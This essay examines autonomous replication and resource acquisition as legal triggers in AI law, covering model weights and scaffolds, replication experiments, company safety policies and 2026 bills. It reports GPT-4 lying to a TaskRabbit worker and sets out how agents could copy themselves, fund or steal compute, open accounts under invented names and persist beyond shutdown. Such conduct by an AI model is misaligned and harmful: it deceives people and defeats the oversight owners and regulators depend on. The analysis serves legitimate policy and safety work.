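# Autonomous replication and resource acquisition as legal triggers in AI law

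## What autonomous replication means and how a law can refer to it

Autonomous replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself on other computers without a person doing any of the necessary steps. It is usually discussed together with resource acquisition, in which the system obtains the money, computing power or accounts it needs to run. Researchers have tested models for both abilities since 2023. AI companies added them to their safety policies, and some later removed them. Some legislative proposals would require a company whose model has these abilities to contain the model, report an escape and take responsibility for the harm. People who draft or apply such a rule need to know what a model consists of and what is needed to copy one.

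### Weights, scaffold and agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The deployer, the company that puts the model to use, is often not the developer.

On their own, the weights only turn an input into an output. To get work done, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes scaffolds as external structures that let a model use tools or split a task into parts. A model that uses a scaffold to carry out many-step tasks on its own is an agent, so a working copy of an agent needs more than the weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, lists the parts of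 a working copy as the weights, the written instructions (prompts) and the harness, another word for scaffold.

A large model is harder to copy and run than an ordinary program of a few megabytes, which copies in a moment and runs on almost any machine. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights. The files came to 1,561 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them that month, which would take about three and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second.

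The model also needs specialised chips called graphics processors (GPUs), with enough combined fast memory to hold its weights. The easiest way to run it is on eight NVIDIA B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for serving models. NVIDIA (2026) lists only its Blackwell generation of chips as supported hardware, but Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips, so the official list does not rule out other hardware.

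There is also the rent, which for Hyperstack's arrangement was $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous running. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for the most recent group of chips at $5.45 per chip per hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. Eight chips at that price would cost about $44 an hour, but the actual cost is probably higher because the group includes a cheaper consumer card that lowers the median.

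Smaller models cost much less to run. One of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues used, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s for $5 to $8 an hour. An even smaller one needs a single A100 chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. A drafter who thinks of replication only as a frontier model copying itself out of a data centre will overlook the systems that are cheapest to copy.

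### The four parts of the ability

The UK AI Security Institute divides its replication tests into obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. To see how these parts depend on each other, suppose a small firm rents a server to run an agent that handles invoices, and the agent starts copying itself because of a badly worded goal or an intruder's instructions.

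The agent first needs the weights. If the firm uses an open-weight model, getting them is nearly trivial, because the files are on the same server and on public websites. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded, the agent downloaded the weights from a public site instead of copying them from the server, though nobody had suggested it. If the firm reaches a closed model over the internet, the weights are in the developer's data centre, and the agent would have to get them out, which is called self-exfiltration and is far harder.

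Next the agent needs somewhere to run. It might earn money by selling work online, spend the firm's money, or break into someone else's machine. If it tries to buy service from a cloud provider, it may face a know-your-customer check, in which the provider establishes who the customer is before serving them.

Once the agent has secured a machine, it has to install a working copy. It moves the files, sets up the software that runs the model, adds the scaffold and instructions, starts the copy and confirms that it responds. A copy that lacks any of these pieces does nothing. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success only when the new copy answered requests.

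The last part is persistence. The copy has to keep running over time, even after someone tries to stop it or stops paying for it. Bills come due, machines crash, and eventually the firm notices something odd and shuts down the server it knows about. The second copy keeps running if it pays its own bills from an account the firm doesn't know about.

The UK AI Security Institute compared leading models in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best on simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and worse on installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The Institute cautioned that success in these tests does not guarantee success in a real setting, where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence and undetected.

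### Why the combination worries people

Plenty of software does one of these things. Backup programs copy files, and trading programs make money. A system that does all four is a concern because it breaks two ordinary assumptions at once.

Somebody can normally switch an AI system off, but Air and colleagues write that an agent which has left its original infrastructure and begun to replicate has "no single off switch", since every copy has to be found and disabled. Speed makes this harder, because each replication in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant.

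The other assumption is that somebody is responsible for the system. A court order to shut a system down works because it binds a person who can obey. Once the invoice agent is paying for its own server, the firm cannot obey because it does not control the new machine and may not know where it is. The cloud provider could shut the agent down if it knew which of its customers was a program. The developer may be easy to identify but just as unable to stop it. A court could still make the firm or the developer pay afterwards, but it would have nobody it could usefully order to stop the agent.

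Air and colleagues treat an agent that a person launches on purpose as a separate threat. In that case there is a culprit, however well hidden, and the weights are no obstacle if the culprit uses an open model. An agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers. If it is a closed frontier model, it has to exfiltrate or rebuild its weights, and it may then need hardware that few places have.

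Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complained that fears of autonomous replication rarely rest on any study of comparable autonomous systems or of the economics. He has a point about the economics, at least for an agent that pays its own bills. An agent that owes $46,000 a month must find steady, well-paid work that nobody traces. The point is weaker for an agent that needs $1,000 a month, and it fails for one that steals its computing power. There is also an obvious comparable system to study.

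### Computer worms, with and without planning

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads through a network by copying itself from one machine to the next. For decades, worms have spread without human help, and in some cases no one could call them back. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites two more from 2017. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

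Worms have been limited to exploiting a list of software flaws that their creators choose in advance, so they stop spreading once defenders patch those flaws. A worm that can plan examines each machine, works out an approach, and tries another if the first one fails, so patching one flaw still leaves it other ways to spread.

Guan and colleagues built a worm of this kind to test whether it would work. They ran it on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU, inside a sealed virtual network of 33 machines seeded with common vulnerabilities. In 15 seven-day runs with no human direction, it gained control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities made public after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

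The researchers chose the weaknesses themselves, so the 62% can't be applied to a real company's network. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The experiment matters here because it shows that planning and self-copying work together in one system with a small, free model. Because the worm ran on the machines it had taken over, each new infection cost nothing, and there was no account for an AI company to close. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to copies that had one. Defenders who find the GPU machines could presumably cut off the copies that depend on them, but several such machines may be running at once.

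Few internet-facing machines have the GPUs needed for replication. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines that are both reachable and open to attack is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory for now. They expect this to become easier as capable models shrink and more organisations install GPUs.

### From a 2023 test to company policy and legislation

Autonomous replication entered AI policy through a test of GPT-4. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. ARC tested whether the model could replicate and acquire resources on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. They then investigated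 whether this program, given a little money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. They found it ineffective at these tasks. However, they could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and had not seen the final version, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both. The team published its own update on its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude on 17 March.

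In a famous episode from those tests, GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring someone, though retellings often present the plan as the model's own. The model did come up with the lie itself, but under a rule about what a system does without help, the researchers' help would decide the case.

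Later in 2023, the same team gave the idea its usual name, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They defined ARA as the ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new difficulties. They argued that the consequences would be hard to anticipate, and that it would be harder to set limits on what a system could do once it had this ability. Their definition does not require the model to escape from its developer, so a law that adopted it could cover open-weight models. A law that referred only to self-exfiltration would not cover them, because anyone can already download their weights.

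Others soon altered the concept. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's version, which gave more weight to exploiting security flaws and deceiving people. People also disagreed about what the tests were for. A commenter on the essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* said that ARA began mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and that readers then mistook it for a danger in itself. The commenter added that "Paul", evidently METR's co-author Paul Christiano, regretted this. If the commenter is right, a legislature that makes replication the trigger is regulating a proxy. That can be sensible, as it is with speed limits, but only if the proxy keeps tracking the danger as models change.

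The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested the model for self-exfiltration and resource acquisition and found no complete success in 100 trials. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for its third level of safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI likewise moved it from the abilities that can hold up a release to a research category.

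Political interest grew over the same period. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain to ban AI far beyond human ability, amid fears of systems escaping human control. Lawmakers who borrow replication thresholds from a company's policy should check the policy's date, because the company may have since deleted the clause.

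### Four things a rule can refer to

A law can address autonomous replication at different points in a model's life. A training-compute rule applies once the developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train the model, regardless of what the model can do. A capability trigger applies once someone shows, or the law presumes, that the model can replicate, even if it has never tried. A rule about attempts applies when a model tries to copy itself without being asked, whether or not it succeeds, so it concerns the model's propensity to try. An event trigger applies only after something has happened, such as an escape, a theft of the model's weights, or harm to an outsider.

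## Choosing what sets off the duty

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, a tester shows in April that the model can copy itself, and in June a copy is found on a stranger's server. Under a ban on such models, the developer would already be breaking the law in March, perhaps without knowing it. A capability trigger would impose duties from April, and an event trigger only from June. A drafter has to choose one of these dates, or some combination, before settling much else in the law.

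### What the declarations and the EU rules cover

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains an early attempt at a rule. Scientists issued it in Beijing that March at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first red line rules out any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that could train its own successor would cross the line even if it never copied itself.

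The wording has a drafting problem because it makes a model's ability depend on approval, which is given for a particular occasion. A model that can copy itself with approval can usually do so without approval, unless some kind of lock stops it. A court would have to either ignore the words about approval or read them as requiring locks. A drafter who wants locks would do better to write a containment duty. The statement's next line, that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", is about conduct, so a model can breach it only by acting.

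The French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It has more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, and urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call itself does not mention replication, but the accompanying questions and answers give as an example of a possible red line a prohibition on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say they do not endorse any particular line.

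Their example leaves out the Beijing condition of human assistance. An agent that can copy itself with its owner's permission and no human help arguably crosses the Beijing line but not theirs. This difference matters to ordinary businesses, which routinely let software start more copies of itself when demand rises.

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists models making copies of themselves, or training other models, among systemic risks. A recital explains a law but imposes no duty. The Act's articles require the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and they presume that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes loss of control one of four risks that providers who sign its safety chapter must assess, and it lists self-replication among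 the possible sources. A European developer therefore has to look into replication because its model is large. Finding that the model can replicate does not trigger the duties, though it presumably affects how much the developer has to do.

### What the 2026 bills cover

The best-known ban bills of 2026 are about superintelligence and largely leave out replication. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced three weeks later instead required a system to beat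 human performance in most domains, which is a higher bar. The bill would also pause work on systems whose training used 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department has set rules.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Neither the sponsors' summary nor these two news accounts mention replication.

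Representative Ro Khanna announced a plan for his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, a few days later. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that it would ban models that recursively self-improve, or repeatedly build better versions of themselves, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The bill would also add controls to stop models from escaping laboratories and roaming the internet. As Stan describes it, the bill has no separate rule on copying. The escape controls might not cover an open-weight model that copied itself from one customer's server to another, because it would not be escaping from a laboratory.

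The text of the British bill differs most from how it was described in Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told Parliament that superintelligence would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. But the draft written by the campaign group ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, does not refer to an AI system copying itself or escaping. It defines superintelligence by its ability to get around or overpower the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Another proposal that Sobel backed, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, included the ability to "escape human oversight" in its definition.

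Sobel's draft covers resource acquisition. One of its four "precursor skills" is the capability to obtain money, credit or income independently, in amounts "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". The others are cyberattack, manipulating people and developing dangerous technology. An agent that paid its own server bills would show the financial skill even if it never copied itself. A minister could add replication to the list by regulations that Parliament approves, without a new Act.

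In this draft, work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill sets off the main offence, facilitating superintelligence. An individual who does such work intentionally faces up to life in prison. An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, and the draft sets no minimum level. Read literally, the offence would cover a firm that trained its invoice agent to go from very poor to mediocre at winning paid work.

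| Text | Copying | Self-improvement | Escape or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | No ability without human approval and assistance | Same rule as copying | No separate line |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples only | No ability without human authorisation | Same rule, if the improvement is significant | No system that people cannot terminate at once |
| EU recital 110 and Code of Practice | A risk to assess | A risk to assess | Code covers losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |
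| Sanders and Casar, with news accounts | No mention | Modifying its own functions is a precursor | Department supervises removal of the ability to subvert shutdown |
| Khanna's plan, as Stan reports it | No mention | Ban until safeguards and approval exist | Ban on changing its own shutdown controls; rules against escape |
| Sobel's draft, by ControlAI | No mention | Ban on automating AI research | No mention |

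None of these bills looks close to becoming law, so for now they are mostly useful as examples of wording. The Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not support Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures on national security risks.

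### Why companies moved away from the threshold

AI companies adopted capability triggers voluntarily before most of these texts existed, then dropped the one for replication. OpenAI explained its reasoning in the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, which bases release safeguards on abilities that meet five criteria. The ability must create a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

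OpenAI classes autonomous replication as a research category, a capability that does not yet meet its criteria for tracking but that it thinks is worth preparing for. The category excludes harm that relies on abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. If a self-copying model caused damage by breaking into hospital networks, for example, the cybersecurity threshold would apply.

In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint that a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic treated this as a sign that the model was getting close to several worrying abilities at once, including replication. It aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

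These are sensible reasons for a company that has few testers and wants to use them where the damage would be greatest. But the companies may also have made these changes because their models were getting close to the thresholds, and that is hard to rule out from outside. Models were getting better at the component tasks at the time, and a threshold is hardest to keep when the next model is about to cross it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* complains that nothing prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high, or from setting none. A statute would at least stop a company from deciding on its own to move a threshold that its model is approaching.

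### Comparing a ban, a capability trigger and an event trigger

Although a ban on an ability applies earliest on paper, a developer does not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested the model, so the ban has to rely on something observable earlier. Sanders and Casar use the amount of training computation. Sobel's draft would require precautions during training, such as filtering the data and not rewarding behaviour that builds a precursor skill. Both approaches rely on guesses about what the finished model will be able to do.

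A capability trigger can set off the duty only once there is a test result. This can still happen well before any harm if the law requires testing before release and, ideally, before the developer uses the model internally.

An event trigger takes effect only after the event has happened. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use event triggers for incident reports, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a loss-of-control event, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The delay matters more the faster copies spread. At an hour per copy, the slow end of what Air and colleagues measured, a ten-day delay in detection leaves time for 240 copies made one after another, and far more if the copies make copies, although the agent would still need machines to run them on.

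The order is roughly reversed when the triggers are ranked by ease of proof. An investigator can document a copy running on someone else's server, if anyone finds it. Ability is harder to prove because test results depend on which tools the testers gave the model and how hard they tried. A violation of a ban on superintelligence is harder still to prove, because two competent experts could look at the same model and disagree about whether it beats people in most domains. A prosecutor seeking a prison sentence would have to prove that it does beyond reasonable doubt.

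Broad lists of warning signs make proof easier by covering nearly everything. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection looks right at least for the capacity to deceive humans, which GPT-4 showed in 2023 when it lied to the TaskRabbit worker. Sherman's House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, goes further, proposing to extend a statutory term to AI that "may possess" the capability to cause a widespread loss of human control. Someone could probably say that of any advanced model.

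The conduct that each rule rewards may be an important consideration in choosing a trigger. Heavy criminal penalties for building a prohibited model give developers a reason not to look too closely at what they have built. Sobel's draft partly addresses this problem by requiring the government to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from disclosing accidental results. It also directs courts to consider any failure to act on test results, which is fair but leaves a firm with no test results less to explain.

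A capability trigger creates a milder version of the same incentive. A developer that wants to avoid the duties will prefer a weak test with poor tools. It could also respond as the legislator hopes, by training the ability out of the model or never giving it the access it would need. An event trigger encourages developers to contain their models well if the penalty is for the escape itself, but encourages them not to report escapes if the penalty in practice falls on whoever reports one. It has little influence on a developer that thinks an escape is unlikely, because that developer doesn't expect to be penalized.

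Some members of Congress have proposed gathering evidence before choosing a trigger. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal testing centre track how far AI systems develop their successors without people, and would let evaluators request developers' internal figures. A 2025 Senate bill, as published on congress.wiki, would set up a testing programme to supply Congress with evidence, and it defines one type of event, an "adverse AI incident". Measuring first makes a later threshold easier to defend, but it takes time, and a bill about self-improvement would not necessarily produce data on replication.

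All this suggests using a capability trigger for duties that are tolerable even when the test is wrong. Keeping a harmless model behind stronger security for a few months costs money, but imprisoning its developer or destroying the model would be a far more serious mistake. The law also needs an event trigger, because some models will pass the test and escape anyway.

### Objections to a capability trigger

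An ability does no harm until it is used, so a developer may reasonably object to a law that treats a model that has never tried to escape like one that has. The objection is stronger if the model runs only on the developer's own machines under close watch.

But the inclination to replicate can come from outside the model. An intruder, or a customer who deliberately launches a self-copying agent, can supply it with a few lines of instructions. OpenAI's definition covers a model that replicates when told to as well as one that does so on its own initiative, which seems right for a law too.

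Propensity is also harder to rule out by testing. If a model makes no attempt to copy itself in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that handles a million jobs a day under similar conditions could then make up to 30,000 attempts daily. The test result is even less reassuring because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Propensity is a good reason to make duties heavier or lighter, but low measured propensity is a poor reason to impose none.

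Whether replication is a good stand-in for danger is a harder question, because some things that replicate are harmless. A commenter on the *Global Call* pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by copying and altering candidate solutions, contain self-replicating entities and cause no harm. Another replied that this copying stays inside one program and is nothing like software that spreads across the internet. A legal definition can probably exclude copying of that kind.

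A replication trigger also misses some dangers, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen without copying itself. Another commenter doubted that a ban on self-replication would do much to restrain a system that surpassed people as people surpass animals, and suggested basing the red line on a benchmark of long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. One of the organisers replied that red lines on precursors are meant to stop development before that point. The proposed benchmark resembles Anthropic's checkpoint and has the same weakness when used as a legal trigger. Many customers want an agent that can run a small business, so the rule would apply to most of the useful products on the market.

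OpenAI's point about overlap is the best version of this objection. If every serious harm from a replicating model passes through hacking, weapons or some other ability that has its own threshold, a separate trigger adds little but paperwork. This is convincing about the size of the damage, but it leaves out enforcement, which concerns a legislature more than a company. As with the invoice agent, an order works only while somebody controls the model, and replication threatens that control whatever the model does next. A drafter who relies on this enforcement argument should state it as the purpose of the rule, because it also explains why copying inside a system that its owner can switch off should fall outside the rule.

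The last objection is that some of the models that replicate in experiments are probably well below the size threshold. The European presumption and the Sanders and Casar pause both start at 10^25 training operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models that Air and colleagues used, has about 10 billion active parameters (the "A10B" in its name). By that rule, it would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Its developer, Alibaba, reported 36 trillion tokens for the previous generation. Later rounds of training add to the total, but they would have to add a great deal for the model to reach the threshold.

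A threshold based on company names has the same gap. According to Stan, Khanna's agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but the open-weight models in the experiments come from other developers. The European Commission's approach is more flexible because it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk by its own decision, but officials have to notice the right model in time.

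A capability trigger with no size limit would close the gap, but it would also cover the huge number of small models and modified versions on public websites, many of them made by students and hobbyists who could not run a serious replication test. A government institute could test the most capable small models and publish the results, so that the duty would start from its finding rather than from each developer's own test. Developers of models that are already public would still be unable to recall the files, so a containment duty has to apply before release or fall on whoever runs the copies.

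## Defining a copy and the acquisition of resources

A replication trigger depends on the meaning of words such as "itself" and "acquire". A separate amendment by Sherman calls for research to control AI systems' ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication", but defines none of these terms. The omission does little harm in a text that only expresses the sense of Congress. If a binding law left its terms undefined, a judge would have to decide what the agent must copy, when a copy exists, and which ways of getting money or computing power count.

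### What the agent copies

A copy is easiest to recognise when its weights are identical to the original's, because an investigator can compute a short digital fingerprint of each set of files and check whether they match. But an agent can easily break the match by compressing or fine-tuning the model, since both change the weights. Compression stores each weight less precisely, for instance with 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the files to about a quarter of their size and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. The altered model may behave almost exactly as before, so a definition of a copy should cover weights derived from the original's as well as identical ones.

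"Derived" needs a limit too, because a model can reproduce without copying any weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested a cycle in which a model writes a program that trains a new model to write the same program. Of nine leading models asked to write such a program, five produced one whose offspring could reproduce in turn. The offspring were toy models with roughly a million parameters at most, and they did nothing except repeat the cycle. A law covering any AI that creates a self-reproducing model would still apply to them.

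Hintze also used a small but real language model to generate training text for a child model. This takes billions of tokens and days of GPU time per copy, and the child acquired only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models for now, so it matters little today whether "derived" includes models trained on the original's output.

An agent can also keep its instructions and change the model underneath. *persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, describes an experiment on a persona, a character with its own way of talking and stated aims, which people had shared online. The researchers trained GPT-4o to support the persona. With another model's help, the trained model then specified training data for two successors, one built on an ordinary GPT-4o and one on Llama-3.3-70B, from a different developer. The original then had to pick its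 own answer from each of 50 pairs. It was right 58% of the time against the GPT-4o successor and 52% against the Llama one, where guessing would give 50%.

Similar behaviour is an unreliable legal test for whether one system is a copy of another, as the same experiment shows. When compared with an untrained GPT-4o that had only received the persona's prompt, the original picked its own answers just 22% of the time, usually mistaking the other model's answers for its own. Under an earlier wording of the question, it chose Llama's answers over its own 74% of the time. Without the prompt, the GPT-4o successor was easy to tell apart (98%), which suggests that most of what made the persona recognisable came from the prompt. A court can check much more easily whether an agent carried over its instructions and memory files.

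Philosophers have not settled which of these is the AI either. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews work that locates an AI's identity in a running instance or in a persona, and argues that two systems can share one "functional self" and still be separate. A statute can avoid the problem by naming the parts it means instead of using the word "itself".

### Copying only the scaffold

The smallest kind of copy contains no model weights. OpenClaw is a free program for running agents, and the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes of text, according to the essay *Personality Self-Replicators*. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, twenty million times as much.

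In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw from its public site, uploads its own text files and starts the new agent. Both agents then send their questions over the internet to a commercial model and act on the replies. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, because they stay in the model company's data centre and serve both agents as they would any other customers.

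This dependence is also a weakness, because the copy stops working if the company closes the account or refuses its requests. OpenAI did something similar to earlier GPT-4o personas, which spread by persuading users to paste in their prompts. Because the personas needed those users, their spread would not count as autonomous replication. OpenAI trained its models against such personas, rerouted suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat interface despite protests. According to the persona experiment's write-up, this worked because OpenAI controlled the weights and the hardware, was willing to act, and no other developer hosted the personas.

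However, a company can only cut off an agent it recognises, and the agent may disguise its requests or move to another provider. It could also switch to an open-weight model on its own machine, where no model company could cut it off. *Personality Self-Replicators* argued in early 2026 that only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent, which would leave a handful of companies able to stop most scaffold copies. Their ability to do so is shrinking as open-weight models improve.

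### When a copy counts

A definition could count a copy once the files arrive, once the new agent responds, or once the new agent can make a further copy.

Counting files as copies gives the earliest warning, but it also includes backups and abandoned transfers. There is good reason to act early when the files are a closed model's weights, but a separate rule on stolen or escaped weights can cover that case, so the definition of a copy doesn't have to.

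The middle test, which Air and colleagues used when they checked that the new model answered queries, seems the best of the three for a law. For agents, it also needs to require that the copy can act on its answers. Biologists have reason to prefer the strictest test, which requires that the copy can itself reproduce. Hintze does not count offspring that cannot reproduce, because they add nothing to evolution. In one of the experiments, a model produced 20 offspring in each of three generations; 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and the rest had errors that kept them from reproducing. But a copy that cannot reproduce can still run scams for months, and a legal test that required a second generation would make the authorities wait for one.

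A copy can depend on more than one machine. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, infected machines without a GPU relied on others that had one. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) described work on much weaker hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour. If a definition required a complete set of weights on "another computer", none of the 15 boxes would count as holding a copy.

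The same post started a dispute over what counts as replication. In another experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed a copying cycle across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials. The devices had an open port that needed no login, so the researchers called the result an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the process ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

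He is right about self-replication in the strict sense, since a device too small to run GLM-5.2 cannot host a working copy of it. For a legal rule, the useful test is whether the spread would continue if someone switched off the directing server. If it would stop, one agent is controlling many devices and can still be shut down. If the agents it had installed would keep carrying out its instructions, the law has the same reason to treat them as copies as it would if they had the same weights.

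### Authorised and unauthorised acquisition

An agent can get resources by earning them, stealing them, receiving a budget, or using computers somebody has already paid for. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists ways people have tried to make agents fund themselves, including prediction markets, gig work, job applications and issuing cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail, but some succeed, and an agent can afford to work for much less than a person. It may not need to earn anything at first, because some hosting is free and some owners give the agent a card number or a browser logged in to a payment account.

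Most resource acquisition is ordinary business when somebody has agreed to it. A firm that gives its invoice agent $500 a month for servers wants it to spend the money. To be authorised, the acquisition needs agreement from both the agent's owner and whoever holds the money or machine. If a criminal tells their own agent to use hacked servers, the servers' owners have not agreed. If an agent rents a second server on its owner's card without permission, the owner has not agreed, even though the cloud provider has. Agreement that the agent obtains by lying, for example by opening an account under an invented name, should not count.

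Honest earnings are harder to classify because the customer pays willingly. It matters who controls the money afterwards. If the invoice agent wins paid work, the firm can still cut off the agent's funding when the fee goes into the firm's bank account, but not when it goes into a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent can open. The test in Sobel's draft bill is whether a system can obtain money "independently", which could describe both situations.

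Authorisation cannot be the whole test, though. The essay describes a project called Automaton, whose creator wants to release self-replicating agents into the world. If the funding and the server rentals are honest, everyone involved has agreed, but there may still be nobody who can stop the agents.

### Five cases under two drafts

Automatic scaling is the ordinary practice that a legal definition of autonomous replication is most likely to cover by mistake. A company that serves a model to the public runs it on several machines at once. When demand passes a set level, a control program starts another machine without human involvement, loads the same weights onto it and sends it some of the traffic. The program shuts the extra machine down when demand falls.

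A broad legal definition of replication might read: "An AI system replicates when it creates another instance of itself on another computer without human action." A narrow one might read: "An AI model replicates when it transfers an identical copy of its own weights, without authorisation, to a computer outside its developer's control and runs it there."

| Case | Loose draft | Tight draft | Sensible result |
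|---|---|---|---|
| A model service starts extra instances under load and closes them afterwards | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Alice's agent copies its text files to a server on her account, as she asked | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An agent opens a free hosting account under an invented name, unknown to its owner, and starts a copy there that calls a commercial model | Covered | Not covered: no weights moved | Covered |
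| An agent copies its open-weight model, unchanged, to a hacked server and runs it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same agent compresses the weights first | Covered, probably | Not covered: the weights differ | Covered |

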